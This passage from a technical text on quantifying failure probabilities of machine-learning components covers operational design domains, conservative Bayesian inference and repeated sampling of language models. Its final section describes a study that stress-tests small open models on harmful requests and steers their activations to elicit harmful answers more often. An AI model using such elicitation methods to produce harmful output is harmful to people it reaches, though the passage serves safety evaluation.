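The cell-based estimates are higher because these networks often fail on slightly altered copies of images they classify correctly. The estimate of 0.234 is a better failure probability than 0.085 only if such alterations occur in use. Zhao and colleagues assume that inputs are spread evenly within a cell, which may be reasonable for sensor noise but not for changes in light or viewing angle. They also assume that the dataset represents the operational profile, although developers often collect equal numbers of each class. For a fault tree, the estimate is more useful as a sign that the network is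 fragile than as the probability of a basic event.

Untested cells are another difficulty. Zhao and colleagues suggest testing the cells that cover, say, 99% of use and assuming that the network always fails in the rest. That assumption alone adds 0.01 to the failure probability, 50 times the sign detector's objective. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) instead test a random sample of cells and calculate a weighted average. This avoids assuming the worst about untested cells, but the sample may easily miss a rare cell where the network does badly.

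Both methods also need a correct label for cells without recorded data. They use the network's most frequent answer in the cell as the label, so if the network is consistently wrong there, they count its errors as correct. Zhao and colleagues concede that this fails in regions where the network does very badly, and suggest having people label such regions, which are the ones a safety analyst most needs to find.

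Dong and colleagues connect the method to a fault tree for a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and cables. The top event is failure to keep a safe distance from such an asset, and misclassifying the asset is one of the basic events. They also tested a ground robot that detects traffic signs. Training it on deliberately altered images, a common way to make networks more robust, reduced its average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81. They warn that such a large loss of ordinary accuracy can outweigh the gain in robustness and make the robot less reliable overall.

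### How finely to divide

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* says engineers should keep dividing operating conditions until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each one, but acknowledges that realistic resources rarely allow this. Ten attributes with three values each produce 59,049 combinations, most of which would have no test data.

The amount of test data required depends on whether the sign detector has to meet its objective of 0.0002 over the operational profile as a whole or in each operating condition. For the profile as a whole, 14,978 failure-free approaches drawn at random from it are enough, however many conditions they cover. If the objective has to hold in each of ten conditions, engineers need that many in each, or about 150,000 in total.

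A compromise is to give rare conditions looser limits. If snow makes up 1% of approaches, a failure probability of 0.01 in snow contributes 0.0001 to the pooled probability, and 299 failure-free approaches in snow would support that limit. This uses half of the objective, so the other conditions must share the rest. The analyst should report the 0.01 as well as the pooled probability, because pilots who taxi in snow and anyone who later investigates an accident in snow depend on it.

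Public datasets can be too small to divide even coarsely by operating condition. Patel and Jung tested whether a car detector for laser-scanner data kept its share of false detections below a limit when the distance, weather or dataset changed. When they counted each frame as independent, 168 of 240 comparisons gave a clear answer. When they instead counted whole recorded sequences, because frames within a sequence are similar, only five did. Each rain test had nine to 12 sequences. Even 12 sequences without a failure are too few to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.22.

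### Conditions with almost no data

In CUBICS's test data, a truck appeared in fog at night only once, and the detector missed it. Herd and colleagues start from a prior of 0.5, which this one miss lowers to an expected recall of 0.33. Reporting 0.33 is more sensible than reporting 0, but the number mostly reflects the prior, and a reader who sees it alone might mistake it for a measurement.

Using an upper confidence limit for each condition is safer for a fault tree. With four conditions, setting each limit at 98.75% confidence gives at least 95% confidence that all four hold. If the detector confirmed the sign in five out of five snowy approaches, the upper limit for snow would be 0.58. Snow's share at airport A is 0.02, so it would add 0.012 to the upper limit on the pooled probability, which is more than the whole estimate of 0.009 in the earlier table. If no snowy approaches were tested,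 the limit for snow would be 1 and it would add 0.02.

If the result is too high, engineers can test more in snow or exclude snow from the ODD. Merging snow with a better-tested condition can make the estimate too low. In the earlier table, rain and snow together have 12 failures in 1,050 approaches, or 0.011. Multiplying this by their combined share at airport A, 0.07, gives 0.0008, whereas calculating them separately gives 0.0041. The merged figure is lower because the test had 20 rainy approaches for every snowy one, while the airport has only 2.5.

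### Deriving the conditions from data

Engineers may not know in advance which conditions matter. *Uncertainty wrappers* are models built around a network that estimate how likely its current answer is to be wrong. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) explains that a decision tree (here a series of yes-or-no splits on measured factors, not a fault tree) divides the intended use into areas within which the error rate is similar. For the sign detector, the tree might split at a certain rainfall and then at a certain sun angle, with each final branch defining a condition.

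The tree chooses splits that separate failures from successes, so error rates calculated on the same data would exaggerate the differences between branches. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) therefore describes calibrating each branch on separate, representative data and calculating an upper bound on its error rate at a chosen confidence level. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) instead uses decision trees to update the limits of an automated parking system's ODD from operating data.

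More recent work derives the whole ODD from recordings. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) place a smooth, bump-shaped function on every recorded combination of conditions and count a new combination as inside the ODD if the functions' values there add up to at least a set threshold. They tested this on two aircraft collision-avoidance systems whose ODDs were already known. Over 99% of the samples the method accepted were inside the ODD, but at the chosen threshold it accepted only 59% of the valid samples for vertical avoidance and 46% for horizontal avoidance, because much of the permitted range was missing from the recordings.

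Such a boundary shows where there are data, whether or not the system is safe there. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous conditions in the recordings stay inside the ODD and that valid ones missing from the recordings fall outside it. The method can reveal combinations of conditions that experts overlooked, but an analyst still has to measure the failure rate inside the boundary and account for what happens outside it.

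### Inputs outside the operational design domain

The shares $\pi_c$ add up to 1 only over the conditions that the engineers defined. An aircraft may still taxi in heavier rain than the ODD allows. The weighted sum doesn't include that case, so the fault tree needs a separate event for it.

The analyst first has to separate inputs outside the operational design domain (ODD) from inputs that are only unfamiliar to the network. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a traffic-sign detector for European roads. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's ODD, but a European sign that rarely appears in the training data is inside it, even though the network may not have learned that sign. Failures on the rare sign therefore count toward the conditional probabilities, and a developer can't exclude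 them by calling the sign out-of-distribution.

For inputs that really are outside, *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives a simple bound:

$$p \le p_{\text{in}}(1 - p_{\text{out}}) + p_{\text{out}}$$

Here $p_{\text{in}}$ is the failure probability inside the ODD and $p_{\text{out}}$ is the share of demands outside it. The bound assumes that the network always fails outside the ODD, because nobody has tested it there. Fleet records can supply $p_{\text{out}}$. In the paper's example of a German stop-sign detector, past vehicle locations show how often cars cross into France. The share of demands outside the ODD may grow as sign designs change.

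For the sign detector, this term can easily dominate the bound. If $p_{\text{in}}$ is 0.0001 (half the objective) and one approach in 1,000 is outside the ODD, the bound is 0.0011, more than five times the objective, and better performance inside the ODD would barely lower it.

Detecting that the system has left its ODD can help. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) divides an automated vehicle's response into reading the conditions correctly, recognising that they are outside the ODD, and reaching a minimal risk condition, such as a safe stop. For the sign detector, the system could switch the alert off and tell the pilots. They would then know that they had lost the alert function, an event that Pai keeps separate from a missing alert.

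In the fault tree, "outside the ODD" and "exit not recognised or not acted on" are inputs to an AND gate. If the system fails to respond to one exit in ten, the gate's output has a probability of 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001, and the total falls to 0.0002, which is equal to the objective. The one-in-ten figure must come from tests outside the ODD, because heavy rain that hides a sign from the network could also prevent the monitor from recognising the rain.

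## Making conservative Bayesian claims from failure-free operation

Testing condition by condition improves an estimate, but demonstrating a very small probability still requires a very large number of demands. Braband and Schäbe considered accepting a machine-learning component because of its record in use. They say this would require 3 million hours of failure-free operation for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4, and report that such totals are hard to accumulate. Their SIL 1 figure looks ten times too high. The required hours are three divided by the claimed rate, so 3 million hours supports a rate of $10^{-6}$ per hour, which is the upper limit of SIL 2. The SIL 4 figure agrees with this rule, and 1,000 devices running day and night would need 34 years to reach it.

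Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation did a similar calculation for self-driving cars in 2016. American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. A self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) reports that Google had cited 1.4 million miles of road testing in hearings before the US Congress.

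A fleet can now reach the required 275 million miles. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo (2026) had reported just over 220 million three months earlier, so at that pace it passed 275 million in July. But the calculation also requires that none of those miles involved a fatality, and that the vehicle and its surroundings stayed the same throughout. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers, which doesn't establish that there were no fatalities. Showing that a car is ten times safer than human drivers would take 2.75 billion fatality-free miles, or about 12 more years at 50 million miles a quarter.

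### Why a convenient prior can be too optimistic

Unlike the classical calculation, Bayesian inference includes what the assessor knew before the test. The assessor expresses beliefs about the unknown failure probability as a prior distribution, which describes how likely each possible value is. After the test, Bayes' theorem gives more weight to the values that made the observed record likely, producing the posterior distribution. "95% confidence" then means that the assessor gives the claim a probability of 0.95, whereas in the classical calculation it means that a component worse than the claim would pass the test at most 5% of the time.

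Stating a whole prior distribution is difficult. Zhao and colleagues point out that people often choose one because it looks plausible or makes the mathematics easy, and so introduce assumptions nobody has justified. The data outweigh those assumptions when a test produces many failures, but the assumptions can largely determine the answer when it produces none.

Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a network's failure probability is below 1 in 100,000. A beta distribution is a popular choice of prior, and one with parameters 1 and 230,258 matches this belief. But it also implies, before anyone has run a test, that the chance of the failure probability being above 1 in 10,000 is only one in 10 billion. The assessor's original belief doesn't support that, because the 10% of doubt might be about a network that misses every sign with snow on it.

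### The worst prior consistent with a belief

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) uses only the part of the prior that the assessor can defend. In the simplest version, the assessor states a confidence a that the failure probability is no higher than a target t, and wants to claim that it is no higher than a less demanding bound b. Infinitely many priors are consistent with the stated confidence, and CBI finds the one that gives the least confidence in the claim after n demands without a failure.

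The proof by Zhao and colleagues has three stages:

1. They divide the possible failure probabilities into three ranges: up to t, between t and b, and above b. Whatever the prior, a single value in each range can stand in for all the values there without changing the posterior confidence.
2. Any belief in the middle range supports the claim. The assessor has committed only to the first range, so the worst prior leaves the middle empty and puts the remaining 1 − a above b.
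3. In the first range, a failure-free record is least likely if the component only just meets the target. Above b, it is most likely if the component is only just worse than the claim. The worst prior therefore puts a at t and 1 − a just above b.

Bayes' theorem then gives the lowest confidence consistent with the assessor's belief:

$$C = \frac{a(1-t)^n}{a(1-t)^n + (1-a)(1-b)^n}$$

Take a = 0.9, a target of 1 in 100,000 and a claim of 1 in 10,000. A component exactly at the target has a 0.920 chance of getting through 8,302 demands without a failure, and one at the claimed bound has a 0.436 chance. The confidence is

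$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.920}{0.9 \times 0.920 + 0.1 \times 0.436} = 0.95$$

The classical bound needs 29,956 failure-free demands for the same claim, so the prior belief has replaced more than 21,000 of them. How many it replaces depends heavily on a:

| Prior confidence in the target | Failure-free demands for 95% confidence in the claim |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 57,127 |
| 0.5 | 32,715 |
| 0.8 | 17,312 |
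| 0.9 | 8,302 |
| 0.94 | 2,144 |
| 0.95 | 0 |

CBI requires fewer demands than the classical bound only if a is above about 0.56. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for cars. An assessor who is 90% confident that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million fatality-free miles to claim that the car is at least as safe as them. An assessor with only 10% confidence needs 476 million miles, which is more than the classical 275 million.

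No amount of testing supports a claim stricter than the target, because the assessor hasn't stated a belief about whether the component just meets the target or is better. Testing can support a claim slightly looser than the target, but only with many demands. With a = 0.9, a claim of 1.1 in 100,000 would take about 750,000 demands, nearly three times the classical number.

The worst prior also depends on what the assessor wants to claim. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn against reusing the worst prior for one claim to support another, because any error this causes will be optimistic. For the expected failure probability (the average over the posterior) after only 100 failure-free demands, reusing the values 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 gives 0.000019. The true worst case puts the 10% of doubt near 1 in 100 and gives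 0.0004, about 21 times as high. After 8,302 failure-free demands, both figures are about 0.000015.

### Where the prior confidence comes from

The most serious objection to CBI is that its results depend so heavily on the value of a. In the example above, raising a from 0.90 to 0.94 cuts the required testing by three-quarters, and few people can tell whether they are 90% or 94% confident of something.

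The 2020 paper by Zhao and colleagues proposes that the assessor start with the fraction of similar systems, after similar verification, that proved free of safety faults in long operation, and lower it to allow for doubts about the data. Failure-free simulation can then raise the figure. Zhao and colleagues mainly have in mind vehicles in which a simple safety subsystem backs up the network, for example by stopping the car. Engineers can verify such a subsystem by established methods, so high confidence in it can be reasonable. The sign detector has no backup, so confidence must rest on evidence about the detector itself.

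Operating history is also hard to obtain for a network. Showing that one earlier detector met a target of 1 failure in 100,000 demands takes about 300,000 failure-free demands, ten times as many as demonstrating the looser claim directly for the new detector. Only products with long service have such a record, and a network trained on different data only partly resembles its predecessors.

Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, try to get the prior from the way developers build a network. They define a network's failure probability as Pai does, call it the generalisation error, and split it into three parts. The Bayes error is the lowest error that any classifier could achieve. It is above zero if, for example, two people would label the same image differently. The approximation error is the gap between the Bayes error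 and the error of the best network possible with the chosen architecture. The estimation error is the gap between that network's error and the error of the network that training produced.

During development, careful data collection is meant to reduce the first of these parts, the choice of architecture the second, and training the third. The assessor uses the evidence from all stages, including formal proofs that small changes to an input don't alter the output, to form a partial prior, and then applies CBI to operating data. The operator restricts how the system is used while confidence is low and relaxes the restrictions as the operating record grows.

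The framework shows where evidence belongs in the argument, but it doesn't provide a rule for converting that evidence into a number. It also uses an idea from conventional software, where good development can justify some confidence that a program has no faults. The equivalent for a network is confidence that the approximation and estimation errors are both zero, which is hard to believe of a network that misses one image in ten.

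Nuclear risk assessments have used formal methods for eliciting expert judgement, which can at least make the choice of *a* open to challenge. An assessor should also report the result for a range of values. If 0.8 and 0.9 are equally defensible, the claim needs 17,312 demands. An assessor must not use any of the demands counted in *n* as evidence for *a*, because that would count the same successes twice.

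For the sign detector, suppose the assessor sets a target of 0.00002, ten times lower than the objective of 0.0002. With 90% confidence in that target, the assessor would need 4,151 failure-free encounters to support the objective, instead of the classical 14,978. With only 50% confidence, the assessor would need 16,357 and would do better to drop the prior and use the classical bound.

### What a single failure does

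Suppose the component in the worked example handles its 8,302 demands without failure, then fails on the next one. The assessor now also needs to specify the lowest failure probability considered possible. If this is one in a billion, confidence in the claim falls from 95% to about 0.02%.

The fall is so steep because the failure changes which prior is worst. The assessor said only that the failure probability was probably below 1 in 100,000, which is compatible with being 90% sure that it was one in a billion. A component that good would almost never fail within 8,303 demands. One with a failure probability of 1 in 8,303, which is worse than the claim, is the likeliest to fail exactly once. The likelihood of the record is about $10^{-9}$ in the first case and $4.43 \times 10^{-5}$ in the second, so the confidence is

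$$\frac{0.9 \times 10^{-9}}{0.9 \times 10^{-9} + 0.1 \times 4.43 \times 10^{-5}} \approx 0.0002$$

Confidence does return if the component then runs without failing again, but how soon depends on the lower limit:

| Smallest failure probability considered possible | Confidence just after the failure | Further failure-free demands to return to 95% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 0 | Never returns |
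| 1 in a billion | 0.02% | 114,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 2% | 68,000 |
| 1 in a million | 17% | 46,000 |

With a lower limit of one in a billion, the component needs about 122,600 demands in total, whereas the classical method would accept one failure in about 47,400 demands. The calculations for cars show a similar increase: to claim a rate of 4.12 fatalities per billion miles after one fatality, Zhao and colleagues require 3.88 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion with a uniform prior, which treats all failure probabilities as equally likely.

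The collapse to 0.02% may be too pessimistic, because it depends on allowing that the network might fail only once in a billion demands, which hardly anyone believes of a neural network. An assessor who can justify a higher minimum failure probability can make a claim that better withstands a first failure. Justifying one should be easier for a neural network than for conventional software, since leading image classifiers still make errors on every realistic test.

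The lower limit also needs evidence, because raising it without any is another way of introducing a convenient prior. A developer who retrains the network after the failure should not restart the count as if the failure had not occurred, because it is evidence about the process that produced the replacement.

### Failures of unknown type

A maintenance log might record a failure only as "alert malfunction", which could mean a missed sign or an alert without cause. Salako and Muhammad (2026) show in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that counting it as a failure but leaving its type out of the calculation can produce dangerously optimistic claims, even with CBI, although this approach seems cautious.

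Suppose a classifier has two unknown probabilities, P for a false alarm and Q for a miss, and the assessor's belief and the claim both concern their sum, P + Q. As long as there are no failures, an assessor who knows the type of each failure needs the same number of demands to support the claim as one who knows only the total number of failures.

After a single failure, conclusions drawn with and without knowing its type can differ greatly. A belief that P + Q is small is compatible with a classifier that sometimes gives false alarms but never misses. A logged miss rules out that classifier. The assessor's 90% confidence might have rested entirely on it, so the worst-case confidence falls to zero and further testing can't restore it. If the log records a miss only as a failure, it hides this evidence against the claim, because the failure could have been a false alarm and the same classifier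 remains possible.

Confidence can recover if the assessor has evidence that neither P nor Q is below some small positive value. Salako and Muhammad consider a vehicle monitor with a target of about one failure in 9 billion classifications. If it fails after about 900 billion successes, an assessor who has this evidence and accounts for the type still needs roughly 10 trillion more successes to regain 95% confidence, about 1,000 times as many as one who ignores the type.

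The gap is far smaller in the worked example. Suppose the assessor sets a lower limit of half a billionth for misses and the same for false alarms, and knows that the failure was a miss. The component then needs about 143,900 failure-free demands in total, compared with 122,600 if the assessor ignores the type of failure. The factor of 1,000 comes from claiming almost exactly the target after an extremely long record. For more modest claims, justifying separate limits for the two kinds of failure is the important step.

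If the failure types cannot be recovered, the assessor can calculate the confidence for every possible combination of types and use the lowest value. For example, two failures could be two misses, two false alarms or one of each. For any given prior, the confidence calculated without the types is an average over these combinations, so the lowest value is always a safe bound.

Recording the types from the start is better, but it can be difficult when the system's action changes what happens next. If a monitor makes a car brake and nothing goes wrong, engineers can't observe whether braking was necessary. They have to simulate what would have happened without it, using data recorded before the car braked. The sign detector's alerts are easier to judge because engineers can check each one against an airport map. Salako and Muhammad assume that such judgements are correct, so doubtful labels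 would weaken the claim further.

### Beliefs stated over intervals

An assessor may be able to state more than one belief about the failure probability. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025), the assessor divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals and states how likely the failure probability is to lie in each. The method then finds the lowest probability, over all priors consistent with those beliefs, that the software will handle the next m demands without a failure.

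Salako and Muhammad compare this with a uniform prior. After 4,602 demands without a failure, that prior gives a 99% chance of getting through the next 46 demands without one, a 90% chance for the next 500, and an 82% chance for the next 1,000. They then keep only the total probability that the uniform prior assigns to failure probabilities below one in a million, between that and a second boundary, and above the second boundary. With only this information, supporting the same three claims requires between about 39,000 and 52,000 failure-free demands, depending on the claim and the second boundary.

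About nine-tenths of the support that the uniform prior seemed to save therefore came from how it spread probability within the intervals, which the assessor may never have thought about. However, the uniform prior is an odd starting belief. It gives only a 1 in 10,000 chance that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000, and a developer who believed that would be unlikely to submit the software for assessment. The example shows how much hidden assumptions can matter, but the factor of ten is not a general correction for Bayesian claims.

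With only two intervals, a single failure reduces the guaranteed probability of future success to zero, however many successes surround it. Salako and Muhammad expect readers to call this too conservative, but they disagree because the stated beliefs are too weak to rule out a very bad component. The assessor can avoid the zero by finding evidence for a third interval, which would support the claim that the software is probably very reliable but not perfect. As the assessor adds more and narrower intervals, the result approaches that of ordinary Bayesian inference. The pessimism therefore reflects how much the assessor has left unspecified. This defence seems fair, but it doesn't help an assessor who has no more evidence.

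### Tests that are not independent

All these calculations treat the demands as independent. In their 2020 framework for networks, Zhao and colleagues wrote that this assumption was believed to have a negligible effect when failures are rare or absent, but asked for further study. Salako and Zhao found in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) that assuming independence can make claims extremely optimistic.

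The model's two parameters are the probability of failure on demand, x, and the probability that a failure is followed by another failure, λ. If λ equals x, the demands are independent. If λ is larger, failures cluster, and so do successes. If λ = 1, every demand has the same outcome as the first, so a component with x = 0.0001 has a 0.9999 chance of passing any test, however long.

The assessor states a full prior for x but only a degree of doubt about independence. With a 5% belief in positive dependence and 5% in negative dependence, confidence at first stays close to the ordinary result. As failure-free tests accumulate, it rises more slowly, peaks and then falls towards zero. Any belief in positive dependence eventually lowers confidence. Varying the belief in negative dependence makes no visible difference.

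A simplified version of the worked example shows why. Suppose the assessor now splits the 10% of doubt, putting 1% on a component with a failure probability just above 1 in 10,000 and completely clustered successes, and 9% on an equally bad component with independent failures.

| Failure-free demands | Confidence if all tests are independent | Confidence with 1% on clustering |
| --- | --- | --- |
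| 8,302 | 95.0% | 94.4% |
| 45,000 | 99.8% | 98.1% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 97.1% |
| 500,000 | Over 99.9% | 38% |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.4% |

A component that only just meets the target should fail about ten times in a million demands, and has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of not failing at all. A million demands without a failure are more likely to come from a test that can't reveal failures. The demands might all be easy, or the software that checks the answers might be wrong. Engineers should therefore inspect the test before running more demands.

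The decline comes partly from worst-case reasoning, since a component much better than the target could easily survive a million demands. Salako and Zhao report that the two approaches agree much better if the assessor gives some probability to software with no faults, but there is little reason to think a perception network has none. At 8,302 demands, a 1% doubt lowers confidence by only 0.6 of a percentage point. With a 5% doubt, confidence peaks at about 93%, so no amount of failure-free testing brings it to 95%. For the sign detector, the assessor can best justify a small doubt by counting whole approaches at many different airports.

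### The assumption of a stable profile

Like the classical bound, CBI requires a stable profile and an unchanged network. Salako and Muhammad therefore restrict each claim to an "operational slice", such as one software version on dry city streets by day within a narrow range of speeds. They apply the results only between significant updates or changes of environment. Zhao and colleagues have extended CBI to cover a move to a new city or version, but the assessor then also has to state a belief about whether the new failure probability is worse than the old one.

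A worst-case prior is conservative only about the failure probability under the tested profile. If the operating record is unrepresentative, the prior gives no more protection than a classical confidence limit.

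## Estimating failure probabilities for generative models

The sign detector always gives the same output for the same image, but a language model's answer to the same prompt usually varies. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it calculates a probability for every candidate and draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same model can therefore answer a prompt correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next.

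In Pai's definition, the error indicator for an input was always 0 or 1. For a model that samples its output, a per-input failure probability takes its place:

$$\theta(\mathbf{x}) = \Pr(\text{output is wrong} \mid \text{input is } \mathbf{x})$$

The failure probability over the operational profile, p, is still an average weighted by how often each input occurs, but it now averages θ instead of the indicator. If the model answers each prompt once, little else changes. Drawing a prompt from the profile and sampling one answer is a single trial that fails with probability p, so the exact binomial limit still applies. The analyst needs to know more about θ if the same prompt gets several answers, for example because the system retries after an error or many users send the same request.

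### Two models with the same average

Suppose model A fails 1% of the time on every prompt, while model B always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the rest. Both have p = 0.01. If a perfect checker inspects each answer and requests a second one when the first is wrong, model A fails only when both answers are wrong, which happens one time in 10,000. Model B repeats its mistake and still fails one time in 100.

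| Event | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One answer to a random prompt is wrong | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Two answers to the same random prompt are both wrong | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| At least one of 100 answers to the same random prompt is wrong | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| At least one answer to 100 different random prompts is wrong | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Model A is better if a checker can trigger a retry, and model B is better if the system sends one prompt many times and every answer has to be right. The probability that two answers to the same prompt are both wrong is

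$$E[\theta^2] = p^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta)$$

An analyst who squares p to allow for a retry therefore assumes that all prompts are equally hard.

Real models can differ in almost the same way. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, had language models carry out 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking for a simulated customer, and ran each task 20 times. Two of the models had nearly equal averages:

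| | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi-K3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average success | 58.3% | 57.4% |
| Tasks never completed in 20 runs | 147 | 31 |
| Tasks completed in all 20 runs | 231 | 68 |

With a perfect checker and up to 20 attempts, GPT-6 Astra would have failed on 29% of the tasks and Kimi-K3 on 6%. Without a checker, GPT-6 Astra is more predictable than Kimi-K3. These categories are slightly imprecise, because a task with no success in 20 runs could still have a success probability as high as 14%. The simulated customer's replies can also vary between runs, so θ here describes the model and the customer together.

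The average is also a poor guide to progress. GPT-5.6-sol, an earlier OpenAI model, averaged 61.9%, higher than GPT-6 Astra, but completed only 82 tasks in every attempt. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) found that recent gains in capability brought only small improvements in reliability across 15 models. On one group of tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests multi-stage analysis, GPT-6 Astra completed each task in either all three attempts or none, so retries would not have helped.

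How quickly retries reduce the probability of failure depends on the hardest prompts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems and at 159 prompts meant to make models misbehave. On each problem, the probability that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. The average of this probability over all problems often shrinks much more slowly, as a power law, because a few problems have tiny success probabilities and eventually account for nearly all remaining failures.

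Using the average success probability can greatly understate how often repeated attempts all fail. If every problem had a success probability of 0.5, ten attempts would all fail about one time in 1,000. If the success probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average would still be 0.5, but ten attempts would all fail one time in 11. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore fit a distribution to the success rates of individual problems and calculate the curve from it. On synthetic data, this took two to four orders of magnitude less computation than extending the average curve to reach the same accuracy.

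### Dividing the test budget

Suppose engineers test N prompts and sample M answers to each. The estimate of p is the average of the N observed failure rates, and its variance, in a formula that Li and colleagues also use, is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{p}) = \frac{1}{N}\left(V_{\text{between}} + \frac{V_{\text{within}}}{M}\right)$$

Here $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of θ across prompts, and $V_{\text{within}}$ is the average of θ(1 − θ), which comes from sampling the answers. Taking more answers per prompt reduces only the $V_{\text{within}}$ term. For a fixed total of NM answers, it is therefore best to use as many prompts as possible, with one answer to each. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same rule for a related quantity.

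With 10,000 answers in total, the standard errors for the two models are:

| Plan | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 prompts, one answer each | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 5,000 prompts, two answers each | 0.001 | 0.0014 |
| 100 prompts, 100 answers each | 0.001 | 0.01 |

Under the last plan, there is a 37% chance that model B fails on none of the 100 prompts, in which case the engineers would report a perfect score from 10,000 answers. This is the same problem as with the video images, because answers to the same prompt are correlated just as images from the same approach are.

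But one answer per prompt isn't enough to distinguish model A from model B. We can distinguish them by testing 10,000 prompts once and rerunning those that failed, which adds only about 100 answers. Model A will fail again on about one of these prompts, and model B on all of them. The share of the 10,000 prompts on which a model fails twice directly estimates its $E[\theta^2]$.

Squaring each prompt's observed failure rate instead gives too high a figure. With two answers per prompt, it would give 0.005 for model A, 50 times the true value. Li and colleagues use a similar calculation to estimate the chance of 20 successes in a row, because it separates models better on hard tasks. Their calculation gives Kimi-K3 17.6%, although the model completed only 13.4% of tasks on every attempt.

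The rule of one answer per prompt also assumes that prompts are free. If a new prompt, including the work of establishing its correct answer, costs $c_p$ and another answer costs $c_a$, the most efficient number of answers per prompt is

$$M = \sqrt{\frac{c_p}{c_a} \cdot \frac{V_{\text{within}}}{V_{\text{between}}}}$$

If a prompt costs 25 times as much as an answer and the two variances are equal, engineers should take five answers to each.

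Sometimes no more prompts are available. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) divides a budget among questions, prompt wordings and repeats. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, the questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. The method therefore used all the available questions before adding new wordings, which roughly halved the error.

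*Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes running every task on a fixed list a few times, then giving more runs to those whose success rate seems close to one half, where results vary most. For budgets of eight to 64 runs per task, this reduced the variance by 12.8% to 33.6% on average compared with running every task equally often. The resulting margin of error covers only the listed tasks, so an analyst who wants a probability for future prompts must add the variance between prompts back in.

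### Variation with sampling switched off

Engineers can switch sampling off by setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of the draw, to zero. The model then always chooses the most probable token, and θ should return to 0 or 1 for every prompt. Failures can still occur, and retries are useless, as with model B. Some reasoning models don't accept this setting, according to *M-GATE* (2026), a test of multilingual ability.

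Even at temperature zero, models that run on shared servers can give different answers to the same prompt. In an analysis quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab rejects the once-common explanation that parallel processors finish their parts of a sum in an unpredictable order, which changes the rounding. The company says the calculation usually contains no operation in which finishing order matters.

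The analysis instead identifies server load as the cause. A server processes requests from several users in a batch, and the batch size varies with the number of requests. If the software arranges its sums differently for different batch sizes, the rounding changes. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a change in the last digits can affect which one ranks higher, and everything the model writes afterwards may differ.

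Thinking Machines Lab published code that keeps the arithmetic the same for every batch size. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), an article by the software vendor Morph, reports that 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs without such code, and that all 1,000 outputs matched with it. Different outputs are not necessarily failures, since many may differ only in wording.

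*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that accuracy at temperature zero can vary by double-digit percentages, while M-GATE reports changes of a few points, although both cite work by Atil and colleagues. Task difficulty probably affects the size of the change. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, and found that accuracy varied more on harder programming problems. Using 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones greatly reduced the variation.

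Engineers should therefore measure θ under realistic server load. If they test one request at a time on an idle machine, every prompt may give a repeatable answer, but this won't hold in service. For the same reason, rerunning a logged prompt after an incident may not reproduce the failure.

### Failures too rare to sample

At high volume, even a very small failure probability θ matters. If users send a million prompts a day and each has a failure probability of one in a million, the model will fail once a day on average. Finding such failures by ordinary sampling would take millions of answers per prompt.

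*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. At temperature zero, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27%.

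To estimate θ with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations so that it produces harmful answers more often, and sample from this altered model. They then weight each harmful answer by how much more or less probable it is under the original model:

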